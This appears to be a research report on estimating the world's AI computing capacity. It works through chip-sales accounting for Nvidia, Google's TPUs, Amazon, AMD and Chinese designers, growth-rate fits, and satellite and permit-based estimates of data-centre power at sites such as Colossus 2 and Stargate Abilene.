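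As a check, AI Impacts compares the total with the training of Google's PaLM language model, which took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 64 days, an average of 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is about 0.01% of the estimated stock, which AI Impacts calls plausible, but a stock one-tenth as large would give 0.1%, which is also plausible. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that the figures are probably peak speeds.

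### Comparison with Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI's running total of AI chip sales for the same quarter is 0.40 million H100e. The two estimates differ in coverage, precision and starting date.

| | AI Impacts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips included | All GPUs, including gaming and built-in ones, and TPUs | AI chips for data centres |
| Purchases counted from | 2010 | 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google |
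| Precision | 32-bit for GPUs | 8-bit |
| Total as published, in FLOP/s | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Total at 32 bits, in FLOP/s | 4.0 × 10²¹ | about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |

AI Impacts' published total is five times Epoch AI's, but it is measured at 32-bit precision and Epoch AI's at 8-bit. The chips Epoch AI counts are about 30 times as fast at 8 bits as at 32, so the ratio is about 150 when both totals are at 32 bits. At 8 bits, the ratio would probably be between 5 and 150, because newer gaming GPUs also run faster at lower precision but many older ones don't.

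The starting date explains only a small part of this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* justifies its late start by the rapid growth in sales. That argument is good for 2025 but weaker for early 2023, when the series had only five quarters of Nvidia sales. If the capacity sold had been growing 2.5-fold a year, those quarters would account for about two-thirds of all capacity sold by then, compared with 40% if growth had been 50% a year. Adding the missing years would therefore raise the total by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2.5.

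Most of the remaining gap must come from differences in which chips are counted. Epoch AI leaves out gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars. AI Impacts' market figures appear to include graphics circuits built into other chips, because a sample from one report includes Apple's, which Apple doesn't sell separately. A price trend for GPUs also may not apply to these circuits, since buyers get them as part of another product.

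Other rough estimates also suggest that consumer devices account for most of the total. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* excludes consumer devices. It estimates 64-bit capacity in 2023 at 5.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the 500 fastest supercomputers and no more than about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the public cloud. More than half of the cloud figure comes from what the article's author calls a wild guess about servers. Even when doubled to convert it to 32-bit arithmetic, the sum is about 1/65 of AI Impacts' total.

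A reader's comment on AI Impacts' older page instead counts four billion personal computers at a few teraFLOP/s each. The reader mistakenly wrote this speed as 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s instead of 3 × 10¹², and so got a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The corrected total is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, three times AI Impacts' best guess for 2023. There are probably fewer than four billion machines that fast, but still enough for consumer devices to matter to the estimate.

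AI Impacts' figure is therefore a poor estimate of the hardware available for AI. Developers can't train a large model on millions of laptops and game consoles in people's homes. Hilbert and López also estimated that people used only 6% to 9% of the capacity of general-purpose computers.

### What the method is still good for

The most practical way to estimate computing capacity of all kinds, or capacity in the years before companies reported AI chip sales separately, is still to use spending and prices. The estimate may be wrong by a factor of five or more, but that is accurate enough for a question such as whether the world has a thousand times the capacity of its largest supercomputer.

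The check against world product is also useful for forecasts, though it only catches large errors. The AI 2027 project forecasts an increase of 90 million H100e between March 2025 and December 2027. At about $25,600 each, Epoch AI's estimate for an H100 in 2025, these would cost $2.3 trillion, or about $840 billion a year. That is roughly 1% of the world product that AI Impacts used for 2015, so the forecast passes easily, as would one twice as high.

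The formula works much better for a single product whose maker publishes its revenue. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from data-centre computing hardware and related services in the year to January 2023, when most of its AI chip sales were A100s. Epoch AI puts the price of an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000. At about $12,200 each, that revenue equals about 920,000 A100s, or 290,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total of 400,000 H100e also includes the following two months, some sales from January 2022 and a quarter of Google's TPUs, so the two estimates are fairly consistent.

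## Counting AI chips from company accounts

Companies that sell AI chips publish their revenue but seldom the number of chips sold. Epoch AI therefore estimates that number from revenue, as in the A100 example, but separately for each chip model and quarter. Its dataset covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. The evidence is best for Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60% of the total capacity.

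### Nvidia's revenue, prices and chips

Nvidia reports how much of its data-centre revenue comes from computing products and how much from networking equipment. The computing part was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next year and $111 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI assumes that 1% to 5% of it comes from software and cloud services. The rest has to be divided among the different chips Nvidia sells. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives give partial figures when they present quarterly results.

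In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's. Epoch AI puts the price of the main Blackwell chip at the time, the B200, at $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion would buy about 297,000 chips. Nvidia's quarters don't match calendar quarters, so the method spreads sales evenly over the days. Of the 91 days, 65 fell in 2024, which puts about 212,000 of the chips in the last calendar quarter of 2024. The dataset's figure is slightly lower, at 201,198, presumably in part because it leaves out revenue from software and cloud services.

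Because these inputs are all uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, each time drawing prices and revenue shares at random from plausible ranges. It uses the median result as the estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the limits of a 90% interval. For B200s in that calendar quarter, the interval runs from 172,000 to 235,000.

How revenue is divided among chip models matters because the amount of computing capacity a dollar buys varies widely from model to model. The table uses the prices and speeds in the dataset.

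| Chip | Price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 0.315 | 26,000 |
| H20 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 0.15 | 12,000 |
| H100 | $25,000 | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 27,000 | 2.53 | 68,000 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 23,000 | 2.53 | 59,000 |

The H20 is a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The dataset includes about 963,000 of them for 2024, close to the roughly one million that analysts gave Reuters, but they add only 144,000 H100e. If a billion dollars of B200 revenue were recorded as H20 revenue by mistake, the estimated capacity from those sales would fall by more than four-fifths.

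### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory) for $100 billion, excluding China. That is $25,000 each. But Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper brought in about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be about 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would be 4.2 million, which fits Huang's count, but SemiAnalysis reported prices of only $20,000 to $24,000 for the chip alone in 2024.

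Some of the $126 billion probably paid for other things. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and in one cost breakdown an eight-chip server costs 38% more than its chips alone. If such servers bring in a fifth of data-centre revenue, as a 2023 article estimated, the extra parts account for 5% or 6% of that revenue, or about $7 billion here. Software and cloud services might add $1 billion to $5 billion. An analyst also forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of sales in 2023 for the L40, a lesser data-centre chip that the dataset leaves out. Together, these explain roughly half of the $26 billion gap, and rounding in Huang's numbers could explain the rest. Epoch AI allows for the extra revenue by assuming higher prices, with a midpoint of $28,200 for 2024.

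Huang also gave a figure for Blackwell, so there are two counts to compare with the model's results. Both run to October 2025 and exclude China.

| | Model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

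The total number of chips is almost exactly right only because the errors in the Hopper and Blackwell counts offset each other. They offset less in H100e, since a Blackwell chip counts for two and a half Hoppers. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so taking the figure literally would double the number of chips. Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell one, since even 5.5 million pieces, the lowest number that rounds to 6 million, would make 2.75 million chips.

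In January 2026, You and colleagues fixed a programming error that had made the prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The corrected prices gave more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions again, which left the total close to what it was before the fix. Because of that adjustment, the close match for Hopper is only weak evidence that the method works. Blackwell is the fairer test, and its 15% error is still small compared with the uncertainty about other companies' chips.

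### Google's chips through Broadcom's accounts

Google doesn't sell its TPUs in the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so its own accounts are of little help. It buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue. For the 2024 financial year, the steps are:

- Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors, including networking chips.
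- Its executives said that custom AI processors made up about 65% to 70%, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion.
- Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

For 2025, the same approach gives about $12 billion. Google's total capital spending grew by about 75% that year, and if its TPU spending grew equally fast, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion.

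There is no price list for TPUs. Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make, from the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps a share m of the price as gross margin, then:

price = production cost / (1 − m)

The sixth-generation TPU v6e costs about $1,750 to make. The plausible range of margins is 50% to 65%, which gives a price between $3,500 and $5,000. The margin alone can therefore change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%. An outside research firm's prices closely match Epoch AI's for three TPU models, but the firm put the newest, the v7, at $8,000, compared with Epoch AI's $12,000. The news site The Information also reported $12,000.

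The least certain input is how much of each TPU model Broadcom made in each quarter. Google says little about this, so the estimate relies heavily on conversations with experts. On such advice, You and colleagues revised it in January 2026 to assume that production switches quickly from one model to the next, so that the older v5e ends in late 2024 and the v6e dominates from early 2025. At the dataset's prices, a billion dollars buys 370,000 v5e chips, with a capacity of 73,000 H100e, or 246,000 v6e chips, with a capacity of 229,000 H100e, because a v6e is almost five times as fast. They also lowered their estimate of Broadcom's margin, which reduced the estimated price of every TPU and raised the estimated number of chips.

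The revision raised Google's estimated computing capacity by 36%, or about 0.8 million H100e, to 3.1 million. The estimated number of chips rose by only 5% and their total cost by 3%, and Broadcom's accounts did not change.

### Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers

Amazon designs its Trainium chips largely in-house, and neither it nor any supplier reports revenue that outsiders can convert into chip counts. In early January 2026, You et al. estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. They estimated, partly from satellite images, that two large campuses Amazon had built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi held about 1.3 million, and guessed that this was about half of the total. On 5 February, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

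The estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8 because two moderate errors multiplied. Epoch AI now puts the campuses at about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025, so the first count was a quarter too high. Those chips make up 74% of Amazon's total, but the researchers had assumed half. Morgan Stanley had come much closer in February 2025, with a forecast of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. It based the forecast on the share of packaging capacity (the final stage of chip production) that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had set aside for Amazon. You et al. had seen that forecast and thought it too low.

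AMD reports a single data-centre revenue figure that combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors. It has disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI uses judgement to estimate the other quarters. For the second quarter of 2025, it estimates that AI chips made up 25% to 40% of data-centre revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Uncertainty about prices makes the number of chips harder to estimate. The timing of sales is also doubtful. According to the notes on the MI300A, a chip AMD supplied for the El Capitan supercomputer, sales fell after the third quarter of 2024, but the dataset's highest quarterly figure, 52,000 chips, is for the fourth.

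For Huawei, the dataset combines estimates from outside analysts, who disagree widely about the company's two Ascend models in 2025. The last column converts their figures to H100e, at 0.34 for each 910B and 0.77 for each 910C, the faster chip.

| Source of the 2025 estimate | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
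| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both together | | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Figure used in the dataset | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis because it gives far more detail, and thinks the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. That is reasonable, but the 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e excludes Bernstein's estimate. The dataset's notes include a warning not to take Huawei's intervals too literally.

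Cambricon, the smallest of the six, discloses the most. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, according to its annual report. Excluding the small chips it makes for other devices, it sold about 110,000, each worth about 0.26 H100e by the best available specification. The total is about 29,000 H100e, far too few to noticeably affect the world total.

### Three totals for nearly the same hardware

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Stanford HAI reported 17.1 million in the AI Index in April. The latest published total, from Epoch AI, is about 20 million for all sales up to the end of 2025. The totals differ mostly because of revisions and because they cover different amounts of 2025.

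Most of the apparent collapse in sales at the end of Stanford HAI's chart is due to incomplete data. Cumulative capacity rises by 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, from 12.64 to 16.54 million, but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, to 17.07 million. The "Incomplete" column in the underlying dataset marks rows whose company accounts don't cover the whole quarter. All the Nvidia and Google rows for the fourth quarter are marked, because Nvidia's accounts ended on 26 October and Broadcom's on 2 November.

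The table shows the recorded sales in millions of H100e. The last column extends Nvidia's and Google's recorded sales to the full 92 days at the same daily rate and repeats AMD's third-quarter figure.

| | Third quarter | Fourth quarter, recorded | Days covered | Fourth quarter, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.37 | 0.72 | 26 | 2.56 |
| Google | 0.80 | 0.31 | 33 | 0.85 |
| Amazon | 0.39 | 0.39 | 92 | 0.39 |
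| Huawei | 0.13 | 0.13 | 92 | 0.13 |
| AMD | 0.20 | none | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 3.89 | 1.55 | | 4.13 |

Sales therefore kept growing, and only appeared to collapse because of the accounting dates. But even the incomplete rows add 1.55 million H100e, three times the rise in the chart. The dataset has no AMD row for the fourth quarter, and the chart's last bar seems to leave out AMD's entire cumulative total of 1.02 million. With AMD included, the dataset adds up to 18.1 million.

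Adding the extended quarter to the 16.54 million gives 20.7 million. This still includes the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips (about 0.7 million H100e) that Amazon turned out not to have. Without them, the total is 19.9 million, close to the latest estimate of 20 million.

### The growth rate

Epoch AI finds that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which means it doubles about every seven months. To get this figure, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, measured in H100 equivalents.

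The incomplete quarters may also have affected the published rate. A line fitted in the same way to sales from April 2022 to September 2025 rises about 3.9-fold a year. Including the part-quarters at both ends lowers the rate to 3.4, close to the published one, so the published fit may well include them. But growth also looks faster than it was because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the dataset only in 2024 and account for one-fourth of all capacity sold in their first quarter. With Nvidia and Google alone, the rate up to September 2025 is about 3.5.

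Growth has also slowed, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. Much of the long-run growth rate comes from 2023, when recorded quarterly sales rose from 117,000 H100e at the start of the year to 534,000 at the end. Since 2024 the rate has been about 2.5-fold a year, below the lower end of the published interval. The interval covers uncertainty about a single trend since 2022, so it doesn't allow for a change in the trend.

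### What cumulative sales leave out

The totals still include retired chips, but chips from before 2024 make up only 8% of the 20 million H100e, and those recorded for 2022 make up 1.4% (0.28 million). Retirement will matter more if growth slows, because the very large number of chips sold in 2025 will start to wear out between 2028 and 2031 if chips last three to six years.

The total includes chips still waiting to be installed, so the number in use is smaller. Sales figures also can't show who ended up using the chips.

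Besides gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, the dataset leaves out smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. Part of the argument for that limit is that the researchers would have heard if another company had reached AMD's size. The known cases support it:

- Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.
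- Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It probably fell short, and even the full number would have added only about 1% to the total.
- Groq, a start-up whose chips give very fast responses, told investors to expect $500 million in revenue for 2025, less than half a percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in nine months of that year.

### How errors affect a forecast

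An error in the estimated stock of AI chips changes the forecast date at which the world's chips will reach a given capacity. If the true stock is k times the estimate and capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the date moves by ln k / ln g years. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves the date by about seven months if capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, and by about nine months at the recent rate of 2.5.

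An error in the estimate for one chip designer changes a forecast date very little. The first estimate for Trainium2 was 1.8 times too high, but correcting it lowers the world total by less than 4%, which moves the date by about 11 days.

Errors in the growth rate are more serious because they compound. The table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Growth per year | Stock after one year | Stock after three years | Time to reach 200 million |
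|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 50 million | 310 million | 30 months |
| 2.7 times | 54 million | 390 million | 28 months |
| 3.3 times | 66 million | 720 million | 23 months |
| 4.1 times | 82 million | 1,380 million | 20 months |

Totals projected from the two ends of the growth rate's published interval differ by a factor of two after about 20 months and by a factor of 3.5 after three years. For longer forecasts, the growth rate therefore deserves more attention than the starting stock.

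A bias that is the same in every quarter changes the estimated stock of chips but not its growth rate. But the Nvidia check suggests that the dataset counts slightly too many older chips and too few new ones, so Nvidia's sales may have grown a little faster than the dataset shows.

Some forecasts are unaffected by most of this. For example, AI 2027 forecasts 100 million H100e by December 2027. Reaching that from 20 million requires growth of 2.24-fold a year, which is slower than any rate in the table.

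## Counting data centres from power supply and satellite images

Sales figures don't show where a chip is or whether it is running. Data centres are easier to observe, because tens of thousands of AI chips need a large electricity supply and a lot of outdoor cooling equipment. Researchers can estimate a site's power from that equipment, then work out how many chips the power would support.

### Finding and measuring a site

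Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. Its researchers found others by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of a Meta data centre. If a report names only a county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and buildings of a recognisable design. They confirmed an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing its buildings with Amazon's in Indiana.

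An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse except that it has cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were built. Counting the fans requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

Permits provide some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air quality permit, and the application often includes the number and size of the generators, the building plans and the owner's name. Many operators install enough generators to run the whole site, in which case the generators' total capacity indicates the site's power. The largest AI data centres increasingly have far fewer generators than that, so this method is becoming less reliable.

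Epoch AI estimates IT power, the capacity needed for the computing equipment alone, from the cooling:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a building's total power to the power used by its IT equipment. When they have no better evidence, the researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators.

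One building at Google's Omaha site, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates the towers' combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a capacity of 211.7 MW under the industry's usual assumption that every three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat.

When the researchers know which chips a site has, they use a more reliable formula:

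IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

### Colossus 2, phase by phase

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the best-documented sites. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began in February 2025. By 8 September the site had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but the gas turbines that would power it, just across the border in Mississippi, were not fully connected. They looked connected on 19 October, so Epoch AI dates the first cluster of chips to that day.

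SpaceX's S-1 filing, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public, gives approximate chip numbers and "compute power" for each phase. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers. The table shows running totals.

| Phase running by | Chips | Server power in the filing | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
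| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

IT power is server power multiplied by 1.14, and the H100e figure is the number of chips multiplied by 2.53. The widely quoted 946 MW is therefore calculated from SpaceX's own numbers, and would be 830 MW if "compute power" already meant IT power.

The images were still needed, because the filing described the last 220,000 chips as the next phase of expansion. By June the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW, which convinced the researchers that SpaceX had completed the phase. In mid-May, Cleanview counted about 59 temporary turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW. At a PUE of 1.4, they would support 930 MW of IT power, but only if all of them were running.

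Suppliers' accounts can reveal a site's power even earlier. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* used disclosures from Solaris, which rents out gas turbines. xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris' 1,700 MW order book, or 1,140 MW. About 240 MW of that was at the older Colossus 1 site, leaving 900 MW for a joint venture between xAI and Solaris.

Colossus 2 is also a rare case where an outside estimate can be compared with a public claim. In January 2026 Elon Musk described it as a 1 GW site with 550,000 chips. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a repost of a Tom's Hardware article, reports that Epoch AI found only 350 MW of cooling and expected the site to reach 1 GW by May. SpaceX's filing suggests that Epoch AI was right, since it lists only 220,000 chips before the later expansion. The forecast was also good, since at a PUE of 1.4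 the whole facility went from about 690 MW in early April to 1.3 GW in mid-June.

Future phases are harder to date. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then. The roof of Colossus 2's third building was half complete in June 2026, and Epoch AI expects the building to raise the site to 1,531 MW in February 2027. The cooling it expects by then would support only about 1,390 MW, so it assumes that mobile coolers will cover the rest.

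### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its estimates for both were nearly perfect. At sites with some other reference figure, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same reference figures after finding larger errors. More broadly, they estimate that their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that means a range of roughly 360 to 700 MW.

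Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. The researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Comparing several kinds of evidence helps to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates of between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

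Corrections to the data can be as large as real changes in capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the dataset, shows Abilene's IT power rising from 421 to 618 MW on 28 October 2026 and to 824 MW on 1 November. The first increase was a revision and the second was new capacity, so a reader who compared only the first and last figures would overestimate the new capacity by almost a factor of two.

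Analysts using similar evidence also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The reason is hard to determine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately and that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

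Adding up many sites cancels some of the random error, so a total can be more accurate than the estimates for individual sites. Errors in shared assumptions, such as the factor of 1.14, remain.

### Converting power to chips

The number of H100e that a megawatt supports depends mainly on the chip generation. The table uses the server power figures in Epoch AI's documentation, with the Nvidia figures multiplied by 1.14.

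| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.93 kW | 0.315 | 2.9 kW |
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 1 | 1.45 kW |
| Trainium2 | 0.87 kW | 0.66 | 1.3 kW |
| GB200 | 2.09 kW | 2.53 | 0.83 kW |
| GB300 | 2.22 kW | 2.53 | 0.88 kW |

The name GB200 can cause a twofold error, because Nvidia uses it for a module with two processors, while most of the industry, like the table here, counts each processor as one GB200. SpaceX appears to count single processors too, since 210 MW for 110,000 chips is 1.9 kW of server power each, close to the 1.83 kW expected for one processor.

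The effect of chip generation is clear when we compare sites. The figures below come from the change log and site pages such as Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | IT power | H100e | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
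| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.23 kW |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 kW |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 kW |

New Carlisle overtook Colossus 2 in October 2026 as the site with the most power, but it ranks third in this table by computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that newer chips will raise computing capacity at Google's Omaha site 4.5-fold by 2028 with two-thirds more power.

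#### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI's disclosures show how much converting power into computing capacity depends on definitions. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives the company's "compute" as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, but doesn't say whether these figures include cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they refer to IT power only, and treats them as year-end figures. It assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier.

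The estimate for OpenAI is about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 384,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew about 17-fold in those two years while its power grew 9.5-fold, because IT power per H100e fell from 1.9 kW to 1.6 kW and then to 1.1 kW. If the 1.9 GW for 2025 included cooling, the estimate for that year would be only a little over 1 million H100e.

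A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e for 2025, which supports the IT power reading. For 2024, it gives 506,000, about a third more than the power method. Spending is harder to convert than power because a yearly total has to be turned into an end-of-year rate.

#### The world's 29.6 gigawatts

Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 GW. Dividing that by its figure of 17.1 million H100 equivalents gives 1.7 kW each, well above OpenAI's 1.1 kW.

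Much of the difference is cooling and other building overheads. Epoch AI, which supplied the underlying data, multiplies the rated power of all the chips by 2.5 to cover the whole facility, so 29.6 GW corresponds to 11.8 GW of rated chip power. It bases the 2.5 on GB200 servers, for which IT power is about 1.74 times rated chip power. The remaining factor of 1.44 covers the building overheads. Without that factor, the world figure falls from 1.7 to 1.2 kW.

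The two totals probably don't cover the same hardware, so older chips may not explain the rest of the difference. Epoch AI's power estimate extends sales by Nvidia, Google and AMD to the end of 2025, whereas the 17.1 million total leaves out much of the last quarter. A complete quarter would raise that total to 20.7 million H100e, which gives 1.4 kW per H100e for the whole facility, or 1.0 kW of IT power.

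That is slightly better than OpenAI's fleet, which is surprising for a world total that includes A100s and Chinese chips. This is probably because 2.5 is too low for older hardware. An H100 server needs about 2.1 times the chips' rated power, including the 1.14, before adding any for the building. A sensible range for the world's stock at the end of 2025 is therefore 1.0 to 1.2 kW of IT power per H100e, though 0.8 to 0.9 kW is better for a site with the latest Nvidia chips.

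Announcements often use "capacity" even more loosely. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) measures progress towards "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029, which can include unbuilt capacity. Converting the 10 GW at 1.1 kW per H100e would add about 9 million H100e that may not exist.

### What images cannot show

Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre contains. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had decided that most of the chips it had taken for Huawei's 910C were other models, including about 84,000 of Nvidia's slow H20s. For most sites, Epoch infers the chips from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

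Satellite images give some evidence of whether a site is running. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans, which indicate that they were turning, and for water vapour above the towers. It also used parked cars as evidence. But a turning fan doesn't show how many racks are full. For a future building with room for 100,000 chips, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill only 76% of the space, the occupancy rate reported for the surrounding district.

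An outsider also cannot see what the chips are doing, or for whom. A data centre training a new model may look the same as one answering users' questions. The tenant's name usually has to come from contracts or news reports, and the dataset marks many owners and users as speculative.

The capacity of some buildings is also hard to judge from outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat. Small sites are a more lasting problem. Those below 100 MW rarely make the news, and together they could hold a substantial share of the world's AI chips.

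### How much of the world the lists cover

In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Researchers have since moved from estimating the number of data centres to listing individual sites. A count of data centres is of little use for measuring AI, since most of the 5,427 that Stanford HAI reports in the United States are used for other work.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled one of the first large public lists of these systems. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each of which had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time it opened. They estimate that the list includes only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

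This affects the findings about the largest systems least, because large systems are hard to hide. The list includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, and their power needs doubled every year. Later data support the power trend, though growth has been somewhat faster. The leading system needed 300 MW in March 2025, so yearly doubling would give about 950 MW by November 2026, while New Carlisle needs about 1,240 MW at a PUE of 1.2.

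The country shares are less certain. The United States has 75% of the capacity on the list and China has 15%, and Pilz and colleagues believe that this distribution is broadly representative. But if the list covers 15% of the world's capacity and China has 25% of the rest, China's share of the total is about 24%. The American lead is more certain, because the United States would have less than half of the total only if it had less than 46% of the unlisted capacity. Much of that capacity probably belongs to Google, an American company, though Google discloses little about where it uses its own chips.

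Companies' share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The increase is hardly in doubt, but the 80% may be too low because public laboratories have more reason than companies to publicise their machines.

Coverage has improved considerably since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the unlisted capacity could be anywhere from about a quarter of the listed capacity to more than twice as much. Because the coverage estimate uses the chip sales total as its denominator, it isn't an independent check on that total.

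Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identifies more than 350 campuses above 100 MW that companies have announced since early 2021. Epoch AI's list is shorter and includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely, which makes it a better basis for forecasts over the next two or three years.

### Electricity totals

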